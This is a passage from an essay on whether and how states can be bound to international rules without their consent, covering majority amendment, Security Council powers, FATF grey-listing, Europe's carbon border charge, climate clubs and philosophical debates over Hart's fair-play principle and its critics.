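Some would deny that any of these rules bind states without their consent. A country that joins the IMF knows that other members can amend the IMF's rules, so it has accepted the amendment procedure and, on this view, any amendments that result. The German international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, whom Helfer quotes, disagrees. He argues that states which accept majority amendment have not accepted the substance of every future amendment, and he calls the idea that they consented in advance "a pure legal fiction".

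Helfer also resists the idea of advance consent. He points out that most treaties do not announce that their obligations will keep evolving. He adds that states can often refuse to comply even after they have joined, and are more likely to do so when they never approved the rule. But this second point is about how states behave, and a state can agree in advance to be bound by later rules and still refuse to follow one.

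It seems more useful to ask how much a state could foresee when it joined. A party to the Montreal Protocol could read in Article 2(9) that a two-thirds vote might speed up the phase-out of particular chemicals. The UN's founding members agreed in 1945 to obey the Security Council in matters of peace and security, but for more than fifty years the Council's practice gave them little reason to expect that it would require all of them to criminalize particular conduct. Advance consent therefore describes the Montreal adjustments much better than it describes Resolution 1373.

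Whether a state had a real choice also matters. At the conference that drafted the Charter, smaller states worried about the Council's powers but won only minor concessions, because they could hardly stay out of the UN. Leaving is also difficult, because the Charter has no withdrawal clause and a state that withdraws from a treaty normally remains responsible for what it owed before it left. If leaving is that difficult, a state's continued membership is weak evidence that it agrees with each new rule.

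Meyer explains why states might knowingly accept such arrangements. A standing decision-making body guarantees each member a place in future negotiations, even if the member's power declines. A member can therefore make a concession on one issue now and insist on its reward later. A state that joins thus trades some control over its own obligations for influence over other states' obligations. A state that never joined has made no such trade, so even the strongest version of advance consent does not apply to it.

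### The health regulations

A recent test of tacit acceptance came from the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2024 its members amended the International Health Regulations, the legally binding rules on the international spread of disease, and introduced a category of "pandemic emergency". They adopted the amendments by consensus, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the US health department (HHS), gave 19 July 2025 as the deadline for rejecting them. The United States had begun to leave the WHO in January 2025, but the department stated that the amendments would bind it regardless of its withdrawal.

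The US government sent its rejection on 18 July, one day before the deadline. RTHK's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* (2025) quotes a joint statement by the secretaries of state and health, who said the changes "risk unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy." The press release also claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Regulations, which define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice.

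9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to international health regulations* reports that Italy also rejected the amendments. Both governments lawfully used the procedure's opt-out. Tacit acceptance can bind a government that misses the deadline or does not care enough to object, but a government determined to stay out only has to send a letter in time.

### The shipping vote

Supporters of climate rules for shipping tried to use a stronger procedure. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has drafted a Net-Zero Framework that would set increasingly strict emissions standards for marine fuels and put a price on greenhouse gases. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), the framework would apply to ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce more than 85 per cent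 of shipping's emissions.

The Framework would amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt such an amendment. It then takes effect after about 16 months, unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. An outvoted party can exempt itself by declaring that it does not accept the change. An exemption would have helped the United States little, because foreign ships carry most of its seaborne trade. To avoid higher import costs, it had to stop the Framework from binding other countries.

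The IMO's environment committee approved the draft Framework in April 2025 and met in October to adopt it. The US government threatened to retaliate against supporters, and members voted to adjourn for a year. Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) calls the vote "razor-thin". National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to drop the Framework entirely. The draft remained the main negotiating text at the committee's next session, but a working group in November failed to agree on a revised version. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites University College London researchers who found that most states that spoke there still supported the original design.

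The IMO had set aside 4 December 2026 for the postponed vote, but on 30 November it gave that day to the ordinary committee meeting instead. Ship & Bunker concluded that adoption would have to wait until 2027 (*No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). By 3 December, observers expected the rules to take effect in 2029 rather than 2027 (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). The next day, the Financial Times reported a new American threat. The head of the US Federal Maritime Commission said she had warned the countries where most ships are registered that backing the original plan could cost them "billions of dollars" (summarised in Shah, *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*).

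A power to outvote dissenters is therefore of little use if they can deter the majority from voting. Meyer identifies a related weakness in standing bodies, which generally cannot exclude a member from a decision. As a result, a state that never intends to accept a rule can still help to weaken or delay it. Willing states could instead negotiate a separate treaty without that state.

The talks also reopened the question of whether states had consented in advance. Several delegations argued that mandatory payments fall outside MARPOL's rules on air pollution. If they are right, states that joined to control pollution from ships never agreed to let a majority impose a carbon price, even if joining counts as accepting later rules.

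### Complete outsiders and the veto

Votes in the IMO, the IMF or the Montreal Protocol create no treaty obligations for a state that has not joined. They may encourage states to stay out, since a government that expects to be outvoted can avoid new obligations by not joining. Resolution 1373 imposed the contents of a treaty on states that had not ratified it, but only because they were UN members. The Charter also requires the UN to ensure that non-members act on its principles as far as necessary to maintain peace. Lawyers disagree about whether this binds non-members, but the question rarely matters because so few states are outside the UN.

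Legally, then, if the Council found a threat to the peace, it could require a holdout from another regime to follow that regime's rules. Helfer thinks the Council could in theory order every UN member to ratify and obey environmental treaties, though it would also need a credible way to enforce the order. But China, the United States and Russia are among the largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and any one of them could veto a climate order. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto a Chapter VII measure aimed at itself or at a state it wants to protect.

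Permanent members can still use the veto after a rule has passed. One that voted for a resolution could later break it and veto any sanctions. It could also veto the repeal of a resolution it likes, which would then go on binding other states even if most of the Council had turned against it. The United States was the strongest supporter of Resolution 1373, and American officials promoted it as a way to export their own counterterrorism laws. A smaller holdout with no protector among the five permanent members has good reason to fear the Council. The five must obey a new Council rule only if they let it pass, so something close to the consent rule still applies to them.

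## Pressure on outsiders without a legal obligation

States that cannot outvote a holdout or override its veto can still put economic pressure on it. They can impose charges on its exports, warn banks about it or close a fishery to its boats. These measures do not require the holdout's consent and do not legally bind it.

In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), the international lawyer Nico Krisch studied how far governments had come to rely on methods like these. Many commentators expected global public-goods problems to lead to lawmaking without consent, especially by strong international institutions with majority voting. Krisch checked whether this was happening in antitrust (the law against cartels and monopolies), climate change and terrorism financing.

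### Three fields

A cartel can raise prices in a dozen countries, but governments have never agreed on a global antitrust treaty, and the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) dropped the subject from their negotiations in 2004. Governments with large markets apply their own laws abroad instead. In *Alcoa* (1945), an American appeals court held that US antitrust law covers agreements that foreign companies make abroad if the companies intend to affect imports into the United States and the agreements do affect them. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that the US authorities had been willing to allow. The companies gave up the merger because they needed the European market.

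In both cases the legal duty fell on companies, while their home governments had to accept a policy they had not agreed to. A government that can already act against foreign cartels also has little to gain from common rules that would limit it, which makes a treaty less likely. Krisch criticises an earlier explanation of the failed antitrust talks for leaving this out.

Formal climate lawmaking still depends on consent. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, a group of leaders negotiated an informal accord. A few countries stopped the full conference from adopting it, but more than a hundred countries later associated themselves with it. The European Union tried acting alone. From 2012, its law required airlines to hold emission allowances for flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European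 airspace. China, India, Russia and the United States objected, and the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights before any airline had to hand over allowances for them.

Terrorism financing comes closest to what the commentators predicted, because the Security Council did impose binding rules on every UN member. But those rules are broad, and most of the detailed standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations are not legally binding.

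Across the three fields, Krisch concludes that international law "retains much of its consensual character" but is losing ground to informal and unilateral governance, where consent matters less and powerful states often openly rank above others. The decline he finds in the importance of consent therefore comes mostly from governments working outside formal law, and much less from changes in how that law is made.

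Krisch's result depends partly on how he defines soft law. He treats it as different in kind from binding law, so he does not count the spread of FATF standards as new law made without consent. A scholar who saw soft law as a weaker grade of binding law would have found much more nonconsensual lawmaking. Three cases are also too few to show how common the pattern is elsewhere. And the decline of consent may be smaller than it looks, because power also shaped international law when treaties were the main way of making it. *From Contract to Status* (Ginsburg 2014), a comment on Krisch's article, describes status and power in that period as hidden parts of the system.

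### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members, but more than 200 jurisdictions belong to its wider network, most of them through regional bodies. Its standards cover matters such as how banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Assessors examine each country's laws and how well they work. If they find serious gaps, FATF's plenary, where members make decisions, can put the country on one of two public lists.

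A country on the "grey list" has promised to fix its weaknesses by agreed dates, and FATF monitors its progress. For a country on the "black list", FATF calls on governments to apply stricter checks to its transactions and, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as limits on financial dealings. The grey list had 22 names in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). FATF (2026) removed Algeria and Namibia from the grey list in June. In October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, after visits to check that they had completed their action plans. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the black list.

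Vietnam is an example of an outsider under this pressure. It is not a FATF member, has no vote in the plenary, and has no treaty obligation to follow FATF's standards. But it is on the grey list, and in October FATF told it to make tangible improvements by February 2027. Vietnamese banks need accounts with foreign banks to make payments in dollars or euros, and those foreign banks have to follow their own countries' laws on risky customers. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), an American bank's duties come from American law, and grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer linked to the country. The bank may still decide that the business is no longer worth the trouble, so Vietnam bears much of the cost even though the legal duty is the bank's.

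Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country joins the grey list. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because the weaknesses that put a country on the list may also deter investors. Listing also appears to change laws. Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than other countries did, especially if they were closely tied to international markets.

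That condition matters because a country with few foreign banking ties has less to lose. Iran has been on a FATF list for most of the time since 2008. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that in October FATF was still calling on Iran to criminalise terrorist financing. Other countries lack the staff or money to comply. The October plenary agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries so they can start with the most important reforms.

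### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism puts a price on the emissions from making imported goods. Steelmakers inside the EU need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which puts them at a disadvantage against producers in countries with no carbon price. Since 1 January 2026, importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen have had to account for the emissions from making these goods, and they will have to hand over certificates to cover them. For most of these goods, importers of less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, according to Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026).

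Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide. The first price, for imports in the first quarter of 2026, was 75.36 euros, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Suppose, using invented figures, that a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel and that making each tonne released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. EU steelmakers still receive some free allowances, so the importer gets a matching reduction. If the reduction covers 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the importer owes 700 certificates, worth 52,752 euros. If the foreign steelmaker had already paid its own government 25 euros for each of those 700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the bill would fall by 17,500 euros.

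The deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce carbon prices, because their exporters will pay for these emissions either way and a domestic price lets those governments keep the money. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (2026) reports that the EU has recognised carbon-pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. The EU deducts only what producers actually paid after refunds and free allowances. Recognition does not show that the EU's charge caused these systems, since South Korea, China and the United Kingdom had carbon markets years before it took effect.

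The EU's carbon border law binds importers in the EU. Turkey has no duty under it to cut emissions, and Turkish steelmakers can sell elsewhere. The charge doesn't depend on whether a country has joined a climate treaty, so clean steel from a country outside the Paris Agreement could face a lower charge than dirty steel from a party to it. The law puts little pressure on countries that export little steel or cement to the EU.

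Even producers that export to Europe can avoid some of this pressure. A company with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean plant's steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its total emissions. Officials call this resource shuffling. Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes a proposal by EU governments to require importers of high-risk goods to show that no harmful shuffling occurred.

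The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) presents the system as a tool to promote decarbonisation worldwide. On 1 December 2026, the EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen it, which both institutions still have to adopt formally. From 2028, the deal would add 417 types of more finished goods to the system, most of them made largely of steel and aluminium. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* (2026), the value of imports covered is expected to rise from 111 billion to 265 billion euros a year. Importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, so it is too early to know how much the charge will change other countries' policies.

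Iceland and Norway will apply the scheme from January 2027. They belong to the European Economic Area, whose agreement extends much of EU law to them, and The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026) reports that a joint committee added the scheme to that agreement. They have therefore accepted a legal duty to run the scheme, whereas Turkey only has to deal with its effects.

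### Treaties that make staying out costly

Some treaties include terms that put pressure on outsiders. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required each party to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Later bans covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep making the chemicals would lose most of its customers as more countries joined, and one that relied on imports would lose its suppliers. Controls on exports of advanced AI chips similarly deny outsiders something they need.

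Article 4 binds only the parties, which must stop trading in these goods with non-parties. Non-parties have no duty under the Protocol to phase anything out. Parties may still trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the Protocol's controls and has submitted data to prove it. The trade ban therefore penalises a failure to exercise restraint, and a state can avoid it by doing its share without joining. This is a useful model for any regime that wants to treat free riders differently from states that just dislike treaties.

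It is hard to tell how much of the Protocol's near-universal membership came from Article 4. The threat of trade limits worked best if parties seldom had to carry it out, so its success would leave little evidence. Industry was also developing substitutes, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The trade limits probably mattered, but we cannot separate their effect from that of the money in these two cases.

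The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, which states adopted a few months after Canada seized the *Estai*, tries to deny outsiders the good itself, in this case fish. It covers fish that cross the 200-mile line or migrate over long distances, and regional organisations set the rules for catching many of them. Article 8(4) gives access to the fish covered by an organisation's measures only to states that belong to the organisation or agree to apply those measures.

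The article's effect depends on what each state has accepted, although the words "only" and "shall" make it sound as if it binds every fishing nation. Suppose a regional organisation sets a quota for tuna. A state that has joined the 1995 Agreement but not the organisation must apply the quota or stay out of the fishery, because it accepted Article 8(4), even if it never accepted the quota. A state that has joined neither does not owe this duty, because of the rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. It remains free to fish on the high seas, subject to the general law of the sea, which includes a duty to cooperate in conservation.

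The Agreement still requires its parties to deter fishing by non-party boats that undermines the regional rules, in ways that international law allows. For example, a party can refuse to let the outsider's trawler land its catch, and the trawler may struggle to find a port that will take its fish. But the parties' inspectors may not board the trawler on the high seas under the Agreement, because its boarding and inspection power covers only ships from states that have joined.

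### Climate clubs

No country can be excluded from the benefits of a stable climate, so other states have to withhold something else to put pressure on a holdout. *Climate Clubs*, a 2015 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes using trade. Club members would each adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making the goods. Nordhaus argued that a charge on carbon content alone, like the EU's, would put too little pressure on countries to join.

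The ten-state game, in which a state saves 2.5 by staying out, shows how a club could work. If each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.4, a lone holdout facing nine members would lose 3.6, more than it saves, so it would join. An outsider facing only four members would lose 1.6 and would stay out. The tariffs outweigh the savings once the club has seven members, which together cost an outsider 2.8. This example leaves out retaliation and the cost of the tariffs to members. Even without those complications, the states face the coordination problem that Barrett and Dannenberg describe, in which everyone may join if they expect the others to, but a small club may never grow.

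Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model of fifteen world regions, using minimum carbon prices of 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club that did more than minimal abatement was stable. At 25 dollars, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all of the regions. At 50 dollars, wide participation needed a tariff of roughly 5 per cent or more. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff left much of the world outside, because joining cost more than paying the tariff.

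Later work supports part of this result. *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs* (Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford, 2016) models a group of countries that threatens outsiders with carbon tariffs. The outsiders can cut emissions, retaliate or do nothing. In the model, the threat is credible and leads some outsiders to cooperate. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) uses a more detailed model of world trade. In that model, carbon border taxes alone do little to reduce global emissions, but a club that punishes non-members with tariffs can achieve large cuts if its founders include enough big economies.

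Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. In *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, Hagen and Schneider (2021) dropped that assumption and found that retaliation can stop sanctions from holding a coalition together, particularly a small one. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since any club has to start small and the largest holdouts are often the countries best able to retaliate. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 is a forum for cooperation on industry and has no penalty tariffs, so the evidence for Nordhaus's version still comes from models. In those models, trade pressure can turn holdouts into members at a moderate carbon price if enough large economies start together.

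### Why consent still matters in law

These cases show that an outsider can comply with a rule without being obliged to, so they don't prove that consent no longer matters. If Vietnam left the grey list and then relaxed its rules on money laundering, FATF could list it again. But Vietnam would not have broken a treaty promise to FATF's members, and they could not claim compensation on that ground. Vietnam would still have its separate duties under Resolution 1373.

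The missing obligation also limits what other states may do to a holdout. They may use retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as ending voluntary aid, even if the holdout has broken no rule. They may take countermeasures only in response to a breach of international law. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty duty owed to the other state. Since a holdout usually commits no breach by staying out, other states have to keep their existing promises to it while pressuring it.

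For trade measures, the most important of those promises are in WTO law. Members have agreed to limit their tariffs and, as a rule, to treat each other's goods equally, with exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges ruled against American limits on shrimp imports, which were meant to protect sea turtles, because the United States had treated exporting countries unfairly. In 2001 they accepted a more flexible version, after the United States had made serious efforts to negotiate. Such pressure can therefore be lawful, but only within limits. Russia began a WTO dispute over the EU's carbon border charge in 2025.

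Nordhaus's uniform tariff would be much harder to defend, because it would fall on shoes and toys as well as steel. He recognised this and proposed changing trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But the WTO's rules on tariff limits and equal treatment can change only if every member accepts the amendment, so the club would need the agreement of the holdouts it was meant to punish, unless its members broke their own WTO commitments.

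Holdouts can use pressure too. The United States threatened to use economic tools against countries that supported the shipping framework, many of them the same tools that a climate club would use against countries that refused to join. Whether a threat succeeds depends largely on how much the threatened country needs the market or the money, so its success doesn't show which country, if either, has an obligation to the other.

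## The fair-play principle and the objections to it

The moral case for binding holdouts rests mainly on the fair-play principle that Hart proposed in 1955. Hart and his successors were thinking of citizens and neighbours, so whether it also applies to states is a separate question.

### Hart's principle and Rawls's version

Hart argued that people can acquire special obligations without promising or consenting. He wrote that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules are entitled to "a similar submission" from everyone who has benefited from their obedience. The beneficiaries owe this obedience to the other participants, even if the rules let officials enforce it.

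Suppose 100 households live beside a river that floods, and most of them decide to build an earth bank. They set a rule that each household must work three days a year to maintain it. Anna never agreed to this and stays at home, but the bank keeps her house dry. On Hart's principle, the neighbours who did their three days have a right to three days from her.

In 1964 the philosopher John Rawls restated the principle with more conditions, which A. John Simmons sets out and criticises in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979). For Rawls, the scheme must be just, must benefit its members, and must need the cooperation of everyone or nearly everyone. Cooperating must require some sacrifice from each person, and it must be possible to free ride by enjoying some of the benefit without doing one's part. A person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do his part. Hart's wording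 required only that the person had received benefits, and much of the later debate is about the change from receiving to accepting.

Simmons thinks Rawls asked for too much in other respects. Suppose a community bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members ignored the ban. A member who waters her lawn harms nobody, but Simmons still considers it unfair because the others are holding back in good faith. He also sees no reason to require that the whole scheme be just before its members can owe each other anything. Even members of a criminal gang can cheat one another, though they may have stronger moral reasons not to help the gang at all. On his view, a person's fair share of the burden matches their share of the benefit. If the bank protects Anna's three cottages and her neighbour's single shed, three days' work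 each would not be a fair split.

### Nozick's public-address system

The best-known attack on the principle is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours find a public-address system and decide to use it to entertain the neighbourhood. They post a list that assigns each of the 365 adults one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and you have laughed at some of the jokes. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you clearly do not have to give up your day, even though you have benefited from the others' efforts.

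One problem with the demand is that you might prefer a year without broadcasts to a year of broadcasts that takes a day of your time. Nozick suggests repairing the principle by requiring that each person's benefit outweigh the burden of doing their share. He then points out that others may enjoy the broadcasts far more than you do, so an equal share could still be unfair. Making shares proportional to enjoyment answers much of this objection. You might owe an hour at the microphone while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half, although Simmons is unsure whether even that would be acceptable.

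A lower price does not answer Nozick's objection that nobody asked you. He imagines people who throw books into your house and then demand payment. Even if the books are worth more than the bill, you do not seem to owe the money. The flood bank is worth much more than a book, but Anna's neighbours also built it without her agreement.

Nozick also denies that a group that has conferred such a benefit may "demand (or seize) payment." Demanding payment is different from seizing it, because you could owe your neighbours a day at the microphone without their having any right to force you to do it. Hart had tied the two together, since he held that fairness justifies the participants' claim to interfere with another person's freedom.

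### Accepting a benefit that one cannot avoid

Simmons answers Nozick by stressing Rawls's condition that a person must have "accepted" the benefit. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have received a benefit but not accepted it. Simmons thinks people have no obligation in return for benefits they have only received, so his version of the principle creates none for the thrown books in Nozick's example.

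A person can accept a benefit without consenting to the scheme that provides it. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood that votes to dig a well because its tap water has turned yellow. A man called Jones opposes the plan, refuses to pay and says he wants nothing to do with it. Once the well is finished, he takes water home from it every night. Jones has never agreed to contribute, but he has gone out of his way to get the benefit, so he owes a share of the cost. If that is right, fair play can bind someone who refuses consent, and the argument against holdouts depends on this.

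But Jones could have left the well alone. Simmons calls such benefits "readily available" and contrasts them with "open" benefits, which people cannot avoid without considerable inconvenience. A police guard that you request for your house is readily available. The general safety that police patrols provide is open, because you would have to move away to escape it. Most public goods, including the flood bank, are open.

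On this account, a person accepts an open benefit only if she takes it willingly and knowingly. She must understand that other people's cooperation produces it, must not regard it as forced on her, and must think it worth the burden, so that she would rather have both than neither. Anna meets this test if she knows who maintains the bank, would give three days a year rather than lose it, and stays at home only because the others will do the work anyway. Her neighbour Boris gets the same protection but sincerely believes that the danger from the river is exaggerated and that the bank is not worth three days a year. He has not accepted the benefit, so he owes nothing, even if he is wrong about the danger.

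Simmons admits that this conflicts with how people usually talk about free riders. He describes a tenant, Willie, whose neighbours spend their weekends making the area beautiful. Willie enjoys the result as much as anyone, but he would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his free time. Willie resembles the unusual state in the ten-state game, which would rather have no regime than bear a full share. His neighbours would call him a free rider. Sam, a salesman, works in the neighbourhood and enjoys its beauty all week, yet nobody would order him to weed the flower beds. Simmons finds no important difference between the two men and concludes that the ordinary feeling about Willie is mistaken.

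This test makes the debt depend too much on beliefs. A villager owes something if she notices her neighbours' work and values it, but nothing if she never wonders why her house stays dry. Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, finds a further problem in how Simmons decides whether a benefit is worth the contribution it requires. On Finley's reading, Simmons apparently requires the scheme to provide the benefit in the way the recipient most prefers. Boris might have preferred to put every house on stilts, which would take two days a year, but the bank could still be worth far more to him than three days. Finley argues that a benefit can be worth the contribution even if the recipient would have preferred a different arrangement.

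Finley makes an exception for schemes that only repair harm their own members caused. If one city pollutes its neighbour's air and then organises a clean-up, the neighbour's residents need not help, even if they would gain from it after paying their share.

### Debts without acceptance

In the early 1990s, George Klosko argued that people can owe contributions for benefits they have not accepted if three conditions hold. The benefit must be worth the recipient's effort in providing it. It must be indispensable, meaning people need it for an acceptable life whatever else they want. And the scheme must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly. National defence and public order are standard examples of such benefits.

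Broadcasts and books are not indispensable, so Klosko can agree with Nozick about them. A bank that keeps floodwater out of people's homes probably is indispensable, so Boris would owe his three days despite his doubts. We can reasonably assume that he wants a dry house, whatever he thinks of the bank. But his duty may then come from the importance of the good rather than from fairness. If Boris must help because the village would otherwise flood, he might have the same duty even if his own house stood on a hill, and that duty would not depend on any benefit to him. Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, combined fairness with a natural duty of justice and a principle about the common good.

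Richard Arneson had taken a different route in 1982, with a principle that Cullity (1995) quotes in full in *Moral free riding*. It depends on whether the scheme could have let people choose whether to receive the benefit. A bookseller can sell only to people who want books, so there is no need to throw books into houses. But nobody can build an embankment that protects only the households that agreed to it. On Arneson's principle, contributors to such a scheme have a right to a fair share from everyone else who benefits. The benefit must be worth its cost to each recipient, the contributors must have divided the burden fairly, and attracting volunteers with private rewards must be unfeasible. The recipients must also either have accepted the benefit or have had no way to accept it voluntarily.

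Arneson's test requires the benefit to be worth the burden to each recipient, which causes a problem when some recipients benefit much less than others. Suppose a third villager, Carla, owns only a shed by the river, and the bank is worth one day's work a year to her. If she too must work three days, then on a literal reading the scheme fails the test for the whole village, and even Anna owes nothing. The villagers could solve this by reducing Carla's share. In a more cautious version from 2013, quoted by Finley, Arneson asserts the duty at least where a refusal burdens those who cooperate, for instance because they have to do the missing work. That leaves harmless refusals, like the evening watering, undecided.

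Cullity thinks that harmless refusals can be unfair and that acceptance does not matter. In his example, every fisherman on a polluted lake agrees to stop polluting and help clean it up, except one, who says he will carry on as before and the others can find another lake. To persuade people who see nothing unfair in this, Cullity compares him to a passenger who rides a bus without paying. Most people think she acts unfairly, even if she harms nobody. Cullity asks what her taking the ride contributes to the unfairness, and concludes that she is unfair because she depends on other people's willingness to pay for something worth paying for, and exempts herself. He rules out her intention to use the bus, since paying passengers share it, and an intention to ride without paying, since she may have boarded with her fare ready and kept it when no conductor came. He also rules out secrecy, since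 a passenger who openly refused to pay would be just as unfair. The fisherman and Boris also depend on others' willingness to contribute while exempting themselves.

Cullity still has to explain why unrequested gifts create no debt. He imagines elves who repair the shoes you leave outside overnight and then send a reasonable bill. On his principle, refusing to pay is unfair only under three conditions:

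- The scheme leaves you better off even after you pay.
- Treating all similar demands as obligatory would not make practically everyone worse off.
- Your refusal is not a legitimate moral protest against the scheme.

The elves' demand fails because similar demands would follow, and if people had to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price, commerce would become so inefficient that nearly everyone would be poorer. Requiring households to maintain a flood bank that protects them all would not have this effect. Cullity counts damage for which a scheme's members are responsible when judging whether the scheme leaves someone better off, so Boris could subtract his losses if the bank sent floodwater onto his field. Cullity does not count lucky side effects, such as treasure found inside one of the healthier fish.

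But the bus passenger could have walked and owed nothing, whereas Boris can escape his debt only by leaving the village, a difference the argument does not address. Anyone who thinks people should normally choose their own obligations can treat this chance to refuse as the morally important part of taking a benefit. A defender of Cullity could reply that a flood bank cannot offer Boris that choice. But this explains only why his neighbours acted without his agreement, not why he should pay for the flood bank.

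### Where the verdicts differ

The table compares what each version implies for the three villagers. In the last row the villagers plant flowers along the river instead of building a bank. Boris enjoys the flowers, which are worth a little more to him than the three days' work, but he regards them as something his neighbours imposed on him.

| Case | Hart's wording | Simmons | Klosko's conditions | Arneson's 1982 principle | Cullity |
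|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks the bank is worth three days but stays at home | Owes | Owes | Owes | Owes | Owes |
| Boris gets the same protection but thinks the price too high | Owes | Does not owe | Owes | Owes | Owes |
| Carla gets a benefit worth one day and faces a demand for three | Owes | Does not owe the three days | Does not owe the three days | Does not owe the three days | Does not owe the three days |
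| Boris enjoys the flowers but regards them as imposed | Owes | Does not owe | Does not owe | Owes | Probably owes |

It is uncertain how Cullity's principle applies to the flowers, because that depends on what would happen if every group of neighbours could claim people's time for such improvements. These philosophers would disagree much less about a village well. Boris would owe nothing if he left it alone, and most of them would agree that he owed a share if he drew water from it.

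A scheme also has to exist before anyone can free ride on it. Cullity (2015) points out in *Acts, Omissions, Emissions* that if a village ought to dig a well but has not begun, no villager has to go out alone and dig his share of the hole.

### What makes free riding wrong

People often object to a harmless free rider by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, considers this a suitable objection to free riding but argues that moral theorists were wrong to make it a general test of conduct. The objection still needs an explanation, since the free rider can reply that not everyone is doing the same.

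*What makes free riding wrongful?* (Trifan, 2020) defends a "shared preference view". As Brown (2023) summarises it, failing to contribute violates impartiality when the people involved share a preference for getting the same good without helping to produce it. This view would count against Anna, since she and her neighbours would all like a dry house without the work, and only she acts on that wish. It also seems to count against Willie, who likes a beautiful neighbourhood as long as he doesn't have to contribute, so it fits the ordinary feeling about him better than Simmons's account does. Boris would escape the charge only if he did not want the bank even for free.

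Brown agrees that free riders grant themselves a privilege they would deny to others, but argues that this approach fails. Nozick's example of neighbours who take turns broadcasting shows one difficulty. You and your neighbours may all prefer listening to taking a turn, yet the demand that you give up a day to broadcast seems unreasonable, so the approach would need a further condition to exclude it.

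Frigault (2024), in *Fair Play Externalism and the Obligation to Relinquish*, argues that fair play can require innocent people who benefit from certain group privileges to give up some of their gains for redistribution, even if the privilege involves no wrongdoing and harms nobody. This obligation is different from a duty to join a scheme and follow its rules.

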